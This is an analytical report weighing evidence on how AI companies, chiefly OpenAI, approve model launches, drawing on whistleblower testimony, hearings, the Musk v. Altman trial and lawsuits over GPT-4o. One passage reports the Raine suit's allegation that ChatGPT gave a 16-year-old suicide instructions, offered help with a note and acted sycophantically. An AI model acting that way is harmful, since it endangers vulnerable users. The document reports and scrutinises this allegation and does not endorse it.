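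Voiding the agreements solved only part of the problem. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Saunders attached to his testimony. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to contact the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open discussion. They also asked for protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

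Their letter does not mention a specific launch, but it helps explain why public statements by former staff are often general. The signatories complained of "broad confidentiality agreements". A former employee who is free to call a launch rushed may still be forbidden to disclose the test results that would prove it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a rushed launch may be legal. Toner told the senators that an employee with safety concerns would have to guess whether any law applied. Mitchell had tried to work out the rules while at a technology company and found no guidance there. She said a potential whistleblower faces the company's lawyers alone and risks losing the salary needed to pay for a lawyer.

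California's legislature tried to fill part of this gap in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. According to Saunders and Kokotajlo, who supported it in their August letter, it would have protected employees who told the state's attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The report must go to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. The act does not protect a product manager who tells a newspaper about a rushed launch. It may therefore lead to more warnings without adding much to what the public knows. In 2025 Grassley introduced a federal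 bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would also cover reports of some dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

Companies also have their own channels for reporting concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covers violations of "company policies" on safe development and testing, so an employee could report a skipped review even if no law required it. Another version of the policy lists leaks to the media and the use of unauthorised communication channels among the matters to report, so staff can use the same procedure to report a dangerous launch or a colleague who told a journalist about it.

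### Testimony and dismissals in 2026

Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that three former insiders testified before the New York City Council on October 5, 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September, testified voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses. A subpoena can make it easier for former employees to speak, because they can tell the company that the law required them to answer.

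Coxon and Kokotajlo mostly described the industry as a whole. Both blamed a "move fast and break things" culture, and Coxon said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people no longer check it very carefully. Gioino's account of their testimony contains nothing about who approved any particular model.

Turner described a specific decision, though it was about a Pentagon contract, not a model release. He had objected that the deal contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and sent Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives. According to Turner, Google signed before they had finished their evaluation. His account of what he proposed is first-hand, and he could presumably produce the pages, but he was in a worse position to know whether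 anyone who approved the deal had ever intended to wait for the evaluation.

A few days before the hearing, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and the whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah point out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising cooperation with outside evaluators (Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They replied that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and Balesni said he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.

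Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. That setting is consistent with both leaking and ordinary caution, and it may have deleted the evidence that would show which side is right.

Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make it harder to learn about launches. Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face hack. Employees in similar roles now have reason to tell evaluators less, even when the company has formally agreed to cooperate.

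### How typical the critics are

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* says that the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman returned, and that most seemed content afterwards. Their support for Altman is weak evidence about the company's safety testing because, although many may have thought its launches were careful enough, they also held shares that could be worth millions if OpenAI kept growing.

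The critics look more typical when compared with other safety staff. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of those who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person, had left the company by August 2024. Some of them may have left for better offers rather than in protest. But if the estimate is right, discontent was probably common among the people best placed to judge how carefully OpenAI tested its models.

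Jan Leike, who had been Saunders's manager and led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, was the most senior of the researchers who protested. He resigned the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew OpenAI's priorities well, but he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. In his posts, he described a long disagreement with the company's leaders but did not say that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, so the timing alone doesn't make the posts evidence about that launch.

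Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised their concerns publicly only after the company released a product. Hindsight may therefore have affected what the employees said.

Former staff are unlikely to have invented their accounts, since few people would risk their shares, as Kokotajlo did, for a story they knew to be false. But they may still have misinterpreted events, and criticism can also benefit the critic. Kokotajlo, for example, now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group whose influence depends partly on his reputation as an insider who spoke up.

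Agreement between witnesses deserves more weight when they have held different jobs. Toner had seen OpenAI from its board and Saunders from a research team, while Mitchell and Harris had worked at other companies. Haggstrom, a researcher who wrote about the hearing, noted that Toner and Saunders came from AI safety, where people worry mostly about very capable future systems, and the other two from AI ethics. He has called relations between the two fields troubled, so the witnesses were unlikely to agree out of loyalty. Still, the subcommittee had invited critics of the industry, and it could have found four even if most insiders disagreed with them.

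Their agreement is most useful on how the incentives work. Harris recalled someone at Facebook who avoided safety teams because the best result of safety work is that nothing happens, which is hard to present in a performance review. Mitchell said that people who work on safety are promoted more slowly and so rarely become the leaders who make decisions. At Google, she and her colleagues introduced model cards, the forerunners of today's system cards, partly because the company rewarded launches and a card was something they could launch.

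## Lawsuits: documents and testimony given under oath

In a lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's messages and question its executives under oath, whereas members of Congress could only ask OpenAI who was able to stop a release. Much of the sworn evidence about AI launches comes from Musk v. Altman, a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure that went to trial in April and May 2026. People who blame ChatGPT for deaths and mental breakdowns have also sued OpenAI. Their suits concern the launch of GPT-4o more directly, but much of what they allege about it is still unproven.

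### From complaint to verdict

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and asks for a remedy, without yet having to prove anything. Plaintiffs typically describe their own experiences from personal knowledge and allege the rest "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it and hope to find evidence. The *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), for example, alleges that Sam Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch of GPT-4o while deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols. Jacob Irwin was a ChatGPT subscriber and could not have seen any of that himself. Words like "knowingly" also help support a claim for punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud. A complaint therefore shows what the plaintiff hopes to prove, but is very weak evidence that it happened.

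A complaint doesn't become much more credible when a judge lets the case continue. If the defendant asks for a dismissal at the start, the judge usually assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would justify a remedy. Other early rulings are procedural. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) lists an April 2026 ruling in a suit by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, which alleges that ChatGPT drove him to it. The judge let the suit proceed because a separate state case might not resolve it, a reason unrelated to whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

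In discovery, a company generally has to hand over only the documents the other side requests. At the end of Ilya Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, Musk's lawyer complained that he had not received a memo Sutskever had written about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had known about the memo and never asked for it.

Discovery also can produce only the records that people have kept. In a court filing in another case, OpenAI (2026) accused Musk and his companies, its opponents, of using disappearing messages to avoid preserving evidence. While at OpenAI, Sutskever also used a form of disappearing email to send the directors his memo about Altman, because he worried that it would leak.

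Lawyers can question a witness for much longer than senators can, and they had up to seven hours with Sutskever. His own lawyer could still limit his testimony. She told him not to reveal what his OpenAI shares were worth, and he obeyed.

The judge then decides which documents and testimony the jury may consider. Under *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), jurors could not see an exhibit until the judge admitted it or both sides accepted it, unless the judge expressly allowed it. Lawyers had to make admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. each day. The order did not give the public similar access to documents that the parties exchanged but never used.

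Judges exclude a lot of material that newspaper readers take for granted. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's firing. The article was hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, and no trial witness had written it. She also excluded the parts of a deposition in which a former director, Tasha McCauley, responded to quotations from the article. But she allowed lawyers to ask Toner about an article in The Economist, because Toner and McCauley had written it.

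The judge excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts of May 17, 2024, about why he left. The date and description fit Jan Leike's posts about safety and "shiny products". The hearsay rule exists largely because nobody can cross-examine an article or a post. It excludes true statements as well as false ones, so exclusion doesn't mean that the posts or the Journal's article were false.

### A verdict about a deadline

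Musk co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early money. He filed his suit in August 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman answered that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop powerful and safe AI, and that Musk had wanted to control the company.

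On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (WMOT, 2026). Their verdict was advisory (Bloomberg Government, *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*), but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

The jury ruled only on whether Musk had sued within the three-year time limit, not on the merits of his complaint (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't clear Altman of the accusations witnesses made about launches. A verdict on the merits might not have settled them either, because jurors could have decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission without agreeing on how it reviewed any particular model.

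Launches came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI had neglected its mission. The judge warned them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's expert on AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices. Nobody had to prove, step by step, how a model went from testing to release.

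The exhibits also cover OpenAI's beginnings more than its products. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails, tax returns and leases, most of them about who founded, funded and controlled the organisation. Two emails from 2015 concern releases. In October, Altman proposed a Safety Board that would be the "second key" for releasing anything potentially dangerous. In November, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of technology that might compromise humanity's safety. These emails are excellent evidence of what Altman proposed before OpenAI had any product, but they don't show that OpenAI adopted such a rule.

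Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no smoking-gun document two weeks into the trial. The judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed. The best-known launch dispute raised at the trial also depends on whose account is believed.

### Who told whom about GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo was a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023, when Mira Murati was the company's chief technology officer. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that jurors watched a video deposition in which Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered, "No."

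Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

Peters does not name the model, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* takes the name GPT-4 Turbo from the New Yorker. The identification is still solid, because OpenAI's lawyer used that name when she questioned Sutskever about the same episode.

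In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. He had been discussing Altman's conduct with three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and they asked him for supporting screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo with a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He sent the memo to the three directors but not to Altman, because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

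The board fired Altman that November. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo had legal clearance to skip the review. She also recalled an email from Sutskever with "dozens of pages of examples" of chaos and lies (*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*).

The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and a colleague, shortly before the trial. The magazine could have obtained the story from Murati, from the memo or from a director who had read the memo, so its account may not be a separate source. It also used notes by Dario Amodei, which don't depend on Murati, but Amodei had left OpenAI well before GPT-4 Turbo existed and cannot have recorded the dispute at first hand. Tech Brew reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to bring up the investigation while cross-examining Altman.

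| Person | How they knew | Their account | Their interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Spoke to both Altman and Kwon | Altman misreported the legal department's view, and the model then went through review | In conflict with Altman in 2023, and later founded a rival company |
| Sutskever | Murati and her screenshots | Altman lied to Murati | Wanted Altman removed, founded a rival, but still owns part of OpenAI |
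| McCauley | Received Sutskever's memo | Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance | Voted to fire Altman and then left the board |
| Kwon | Knew what he had advised | Known mainly through Murati | Still an OpenAI executive |
| Altman | Took part in the conversation | Answered general questions about his honesty | Defendant and chief executive |

The accusation also became more serious when Molo questioned David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side had hired. Molo asked him to respond to a list of alleged facts. According to Piedmont Exedra, one was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. This contradicts Murati's testimony that the model went through the board. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about nonprofit governance and is not evidence that the review was skipped. Schizer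 charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case.

### What Sutskever did not know

Sutskever's deposition is the best evidence of how much these accounts depend on each other. He told Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time because of what others had told him.

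He had not learned any new facts that changed his view, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called second-hand knowledge useful but "an invitation for further investigation". In the memo, he had suggested several people for the directors to talk to. He did not discuss following up on those suggestions with the directors and didn't know whether anyone had followed up.

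These admissions deserve considerable weight because they make Sutskever look careless. But he had reasons to favor OpenAI. He testified that he still had a financial interest in the company, that its value had increased since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His answers about whom he had and hadn't spoken to are more reliable than his change of tone, because Murati or Kwon could have contradicted them.

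The directors, the memo and at least some of the later retellings therefore rely on Murati's account. Adding Sutskever's and McCauley's testimony to hers should raise the likelihood ratio only slightly, even though all three testified under oath. The oath gives Sutskever a reason to report accurately what Murati told him, but he didn't witness her conversation with Altman.

Murati's account is fairly strong. She took part in both conversations, and Kwon could have contradicted her. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but that can't explain why she gave Sutskever the screenshots in 2023, before the company existed. A wish to weaken Altman, then her boss, might explain it, and she did become interim chief executive when the board fired him. But she testified that the firing had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and said her criticism of Altman was entirely about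 management. Her evidence that the model went through the board also undercut the version that Musk's lawyer preferred.

### What Kwon and Altman could add

Kwon is the most important independent witness because he knew what he had told Altman, but the public knows his side mainly through Murati. If her screenshots include messages he typed, those are his own words from the time and don't depend on her memory. She chose which messages to pass on, though, so judging them fairly would still require the ones before and after. Eddy asked Sutskever whether Kwon had been "disturbed" by his discussions with Altman, which only Kwon can really answer. Kwon is OpenAI's chief strategy officer and would be contradicting his boss, so his messages from 2023 would be better evidence than anything he might say today.

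Altman's reported replies were much more general. Asked at the start of his cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). According to the Daily Journal, he said that he typically tells the truth but has told the occasional lie. He also acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive. None of these answers covers what he told Murati or what he had heard from the legal department before he spoke to her.

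That gap matters because Altman could have made a false statement without lying. He may have misunderstood Kwon or relied on someone else in the legal department, or Kwon may have given him a tentative answer that he repeated as a firm one. Murati's testimony makes it likely that Altman told her something Kwon didn't agree with. It is weaker evidence that Altman knew Kwon disagreed. It is also evidence against the claim that GPT-4 Turbo skipped review.

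It is also unclear whether the rules required a review. Murati sent the model to the DSB "to be safe", which suggests she may not have been certain. The DSB's written rules from 2023 would help answer this, and its minutes would show when it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo and how thoroughly. Microsoft took part in the DSB and may have its own copies, which would be especially valuable because they would not have passed through Murati, Sutskever or OpenAI.

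### The GPT-4 features and Rosie Campbell

An earlier accusation against Altman doesn't depend on Murati's screenshots. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

Toner made a similar complaint on a podcast in May 2024, two years before the trial. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune (2024)). She may have meant the GPT-4 features, but the quoted remark doesn't mention them. She was on the board at the time, so she could know first-hand what Altman told the directors and what she found when she checked. But the account of the three features may well come from her too,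 in which case it and the podcast remark both come from one source.

This accusation would be easier to settle than the one about GPT-4 Turbo, because it requires only the minutes of the board meeting and the committee's dated list of approvals. If they showed that the committee had given one approval instead of three, Altman misinformed the board, though he might have been mistaken or have expected the other two to follow. The records would not show that OpenAI released the unapproved features to anyone.

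Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified live for Musk's side. Besides describing the Indian test of GPT-4, she said OpenAI had shifted from research towards products and closed both of its long-term safety teams. About half of her team left instead of moving to other jobs at OpenAI. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of the company's priorities, but it contains little about who approved any launch.

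Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she acknowledged that building artificial general intelligence probably required significant funding, and said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company (TechCrunch). Her concession about funding weakened Musk's case against commercial products, so she had no obvious motive to make it unless she believed it. Her comparison with xAI embarrassed Musk but is poor evidence about either company's launches, since she was only guessing about xAI.

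Campbell also explained why she signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023. She feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and that its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Given her answer, the hundreds of signatures on that letter are not reliable evidence that staff had confidence in how Altman ran launches.

### Suits over harm to users

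Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note, and they blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy (Fortune (2025)). They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, launching it earlier than planned to beat Google.

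*OpenAI, Altman face California product liability claims over teen's suicide* (Whitford, 2025) dates the launch of GPT-4o to "earlier this year", but the model came out in May 2024, more than a year before the suit and a day before a Google event. The order of the two events was public, and Toner had mentioned it to the Senate in 2024. To prove that OpenAI moved its launch because of Google, the Raines would need an earlier schedule and a message explaining the change. They could not have obtained either through discovery before they filed the suit. Someone could have leaked them, but the claim is as likely to be an inference from the two dates.

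Later plaintiffs have made the same accusation in stronger terms. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into one week. It quotes an employee who complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains nearly the same sentences and also quotes the employee's next remark, "We basically failed at the process."

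Those words come from an anonymous source in a July 2024 Washington Post article, so the complaints add no new witness. Plaintiffs' lawyers also have no reason to repeat the OpenAI representative's statement to the Post that a week had been enough.

| Allegation about GPT-4o's launch | Earlier public basis | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested for one week | The Post's article, which OpenAI did not dispute on this point | Test records, though this is already well supported |
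| OpenAI planned the party before the results | The Post's article | Dated invitations |
| OpenAI moved the launch to beat Google | The dates of the two events | An earlier schedule and the reason for the change |
| Altman overruled the safety team | The Post's report that leaders had set the date | A request for more time and his refusal |
| Altman bypassed safety protocols | The Post's report of a hurried process, in which nobody quoted alleged a skipped test | The protocols and a list of completed tests |

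Lawyers' wording can also change the meaning of a public statement. Altman responded to the criticism of OpenAI's safety culture by writing that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. The Carrier complaint presents this as evidence that Altman agreed with his critics, while the Lines complaint calls it one of his "hollow assurances".

The Lines complaint also draws on the Musk litigation, alleging that Sutskever "spent a year documenting" his concerns. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which is different from documenting concerns. He collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. He sent the memo about six months before GPT-4o came out, so it may support a claim about Altman's character but can't be evidence of what happened at that launch.

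The cases could still produce better evidence. In January 2026, a judge heard a request to coordinate eight of the California suits (*ChatGPT product liability cases coordination* (2026)). Coordination would put them before one judge, who could organise discovery so that OpenAI doesn't have to produce the same documents separately for each family.

It is unclear what discovery in these suits had produced by late 2026. The June complaints suggest that the plaintiffs had little new to quote about the launch, because a message from Altman refusing more time would have been far more damaging than the two-year-old newspaper quotation they used. But this is weak evidence that no such message exists, since OpenAI may not have handed over the relevant files yet, and courts often forbid lawyers to publish confidential documents or use them in other cases.

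### What courts leave out

Lawyers choose exhibits to win, and the way they present those exhibits can influence a witness. At Sutskever's deposition, lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft objected that Musk's side had shown him documents with passages already highlighted, while giving the other lawyers clean copies. Public excerpts of the deposition also skip long stretches, including everything between pages 132 and 166. Opposing lawyers can add context that the other side left out, but neither side has a reason to add material that is useful only to historians of AI launches.

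Evidence of legal advice is especially hard to obtain. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and it could cover a general counsel's opinion on whether a model needs a safety review. Murati's account of what Kwon said is therefore unusual, since at many companies the equivalent conversation would never become public.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal, and the firm's lawyers interviewed Sutskever. Musk asked the judge to exclude the findings from the trial, partly because he thought OpenAI had been selective about which privileged material it disclosed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let witnesses mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation. This prevented OpenAI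 from relying on the firm's reputation without exposing its work to scrutiny, but the jury also never learned what the investigators had concluded about Altman.

The judge in this case, however, denied most of the two sides' requests to seal documents filed before the trial. Large parts of Sutskever's deposition, which was originally marked "highly confidential", are now public.

Witnesses' memories are a more serious weakness. Sutskever testified almost two years after he wrote his memo. He could not remember when the directors had asked for it or exactly what they had said, and he thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown Murati the final version. He remembered other things in detail, such as a call with Anthropic's leaders about a possible merger in the days after the firing. When a witness's memory and the memo differ on what people believed in 2023, the memo is usually the better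 guide, even though it is one-sided.

Settlements can keep the most informative documents from becoming public, because a company has the most reason to settle when the documents it has handed over are damaging. For example, discovery in 20 suits about rushed launches might turn up damaging documents in ten and harmless ones in the other ten. If companies settle eight of the suits with damaging documents and three of the others, nine go to trial. Damaging documents then come out in only two of those nine (22%), although they existed in half of the original 20.

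## How far practice departs from the written rules

Interviews, leaks and court records have produced about a dozen cases in which outsiders can compare what a company did before a launch with what its rules required. Critics can use them to build an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Written rules give review bodies a say over releases.
2. In several documented launches, someone skipped, disputed or hurried the review, or the rules did not call for one.
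3. Those launches are typical.
4. Real authority over releases therefore lies mainly with executives and launch dates.

Most of the cases are fairly well documented, but the evidence that they are typical is much weaker. The conclusion also combines a claim about executives with a claim about dates, and the evidence for each is different.

### How much say reviewers have

A reviewer's say in a decision can range from a chance to comment to a veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision on Risk Reports with the chief executive. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name its reviewers.

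OpenAI, for example, would depart from its written rules if it launched a model above the High threshold without the Safeguards Report that its framework requires. Executives who reject advice do not break the rules if the rules let them reject it.

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed OpenAI's models in 2022 and 2023, may have had a stronger right to stop a release, but its written rules are not public. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director during that period, testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the Musk trial for The Verge. She also called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" because there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. If she is right, few test results will oblige anyone to stop a launch, and whoever interprets ambiguous results will tend to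 have the real authority.

The widest documented gap between formal and real authority at OpenAI concerns the board of directors. In November 2023 the board exercised its right to dismiss Sam Altman, and he returned about a week later. Altman later said in a podcast interview that the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. California Insider reports that when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him at the trial, he clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. The old directors therefore kept their formal authority throughout, but used it to approve an outcome they had not wanted.

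According to Local News Matters (2026), one of Altman's conditions for returning to OpenAI was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". He now runs both OpenAI's business and the foundation that oversees it. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he could fire himself, Altman eventually answered that he had "no present intent of doing so".

This evidence doesn't prove that the board is powerless over launches, because directors who couldn't remove a popular chief executive might still be able to delay a product. But under the Preparedness Framework only the board can overrule the chief executive on a release, and the current directors may hesitate to do so because they know their predecessors tried to remove him and failed.

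### The known cases

The table groups the best-documented cases by how practice departed from the rules. It leaves out late system cards, which concern publication more than approval.

| Case | Kind of gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Review skipped, then done afterwards | Strong, because Microsoft admitted it |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Outside directors not told, but no known rule required it | Strong that they were not told |
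| Three GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | Approvals allegedly misreported to the board | Fairly weak, probably one source |
| Bard, March 2023 | Reviewers' advice removed | Moderate, since both sides agree the text changed |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Need for review disputed, but review done | Fairly strong, with one first-hand witness |
| Meta's chatbots for minors, 2024 | Staff warnings rejected | Moderate, from documents filed by Meta's opponent |
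| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Review hurried | Strong, because OpenAI accepts that it took a week |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | None, launch delayed after a worrying test | Moderate, from staff with the company's cooperation |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts had no formal force | Strong, because OpenAI admitted it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Dispute over when a duty to publish applied | Strong on most dates, but the dispute is about a definition |
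| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None, launch cancelled after tests | Fairly strong, from a named official |

Only the Indian test looks like a probable breach of a rule about review, and the wording of that rule is unknown. OpenAI rushed its review of GPT-4o, but nobody quoted in the press alleged that it skipped a required test. Whether Google broke a rule with Bard depends on whether its reviewers were entitled to make a recommendation. The table as a whole is not enough to show that companies break their own safety rules.

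OpenAI's rules allowed it to launch the April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts, which suggests that the rules covered too little.

Meta's case shows why it helps to distinguish authority from compliance. If Mark Zuckerberg approved chatbot companions for minors despite his safety staff's warnings, this is good evidence that he had real authority over the decision. But no known rule at Meta gave those staff a veto, so he may have made a bad decision without departing from any procedure.

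GPT-4 Turbo is the best-documented case of a review that took place despite pressure to skip it. Altman, the chief executive, told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the review was unnecessary, but this evidently wasn't enough to cancel it. The review happened because Murati had the rank and persistence to check with a colleague whether this was true. A junior product manager who was told the same thing might have skipped the review.

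### ChatGPT's launch and the board

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026, Toner said she had learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". It led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Daily Journal described her testimony as part of Musk's effort to show that OpenAI had concealed important decisions from its board.

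Toner had said the same on a podcast two years earlier, Quartz reported. Her story has been consistent, but the podcast and the deposition are still one source because both accounts are hers. A second director, Shivon Zilis, testified that all the directors had been extremely concerned that the "whole massive thing" went ahead without "any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally.

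Zilis is a weaker witness than Toner. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Robertson and colleagues observed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. The Khaleej Times article also presents her remark as a sign of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release, which would mean the directors knew about the release beforehand. The fuller quotation reads more like a complaint made afterwards. The word "massive" also suggests hindsight, since ChatGPT was not yet massive on the day it came out.

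"The board" in these accounts must mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were also directors.

In 2024 Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal, answered Toner publicly. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project" to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months (Business Insider quotes their reply). Neither man was on the board in 2022. The quoted passage gives a reason why it might not have mattered that the directors learned of the launch late, but it does not deny that they did.

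The reason is partly sound, because outside developers could already build products on GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT added few new dangerous abilities. But OpenAI was still making a new decision when it let anyone with a web browser talk to the model for free. Many of the later problems with chatbots, such as flattery and emotional dependence, come from that kind of use.

Taylor and Summers also cited the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. According to The Decoder, the review covered dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, and Taylor and Summers said it showed that safety concerns had not required a change of leadership. The review was about why the board fired Altman, which is a different question from whether he should have told the board about a launch. Toner complained that OpenAI had not published the full results.

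In a January 2025 Bloomberg interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #10*, Altman said he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the claim that he hadn't told the board. He agreed that he had not announced ChatGPT as "a huge deal", and conceded more generally that the directors "did not understand the full picture" because OpenAI was moving so quickly. At the trial he rejected, in general terms, his former colleagues' accounts of his honesty and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He may have mentioned a chatbot to the directors without telling them when it would come out, which would make both his memory and Toner's accurate.

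Whether Altman should have told the board about ChatGPT's launch depends partly on how big OpenAI expected it to be in November 2022. Willison (2023) quotes an Atlantic article reporting that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. Others had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

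Altman's launch-day posts, reproduced in Willison (2025), are better evidence because he wrote them before he knew the result. He called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release", though he also wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think". Brockman later told Forbes that none of the staff had been "that enamored by it", and OpenAI reportedly came close to not releasing it. A year after the launch, according to Business Insider, Brockman recalled that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. William Fedus, another employee, remembered that Meta had pulled its chatbot, Galactica, shortly before ChatGPT came out because it produced false information. OpenAI's staff therefore had a recent example of a modest research demo going wrong in public.

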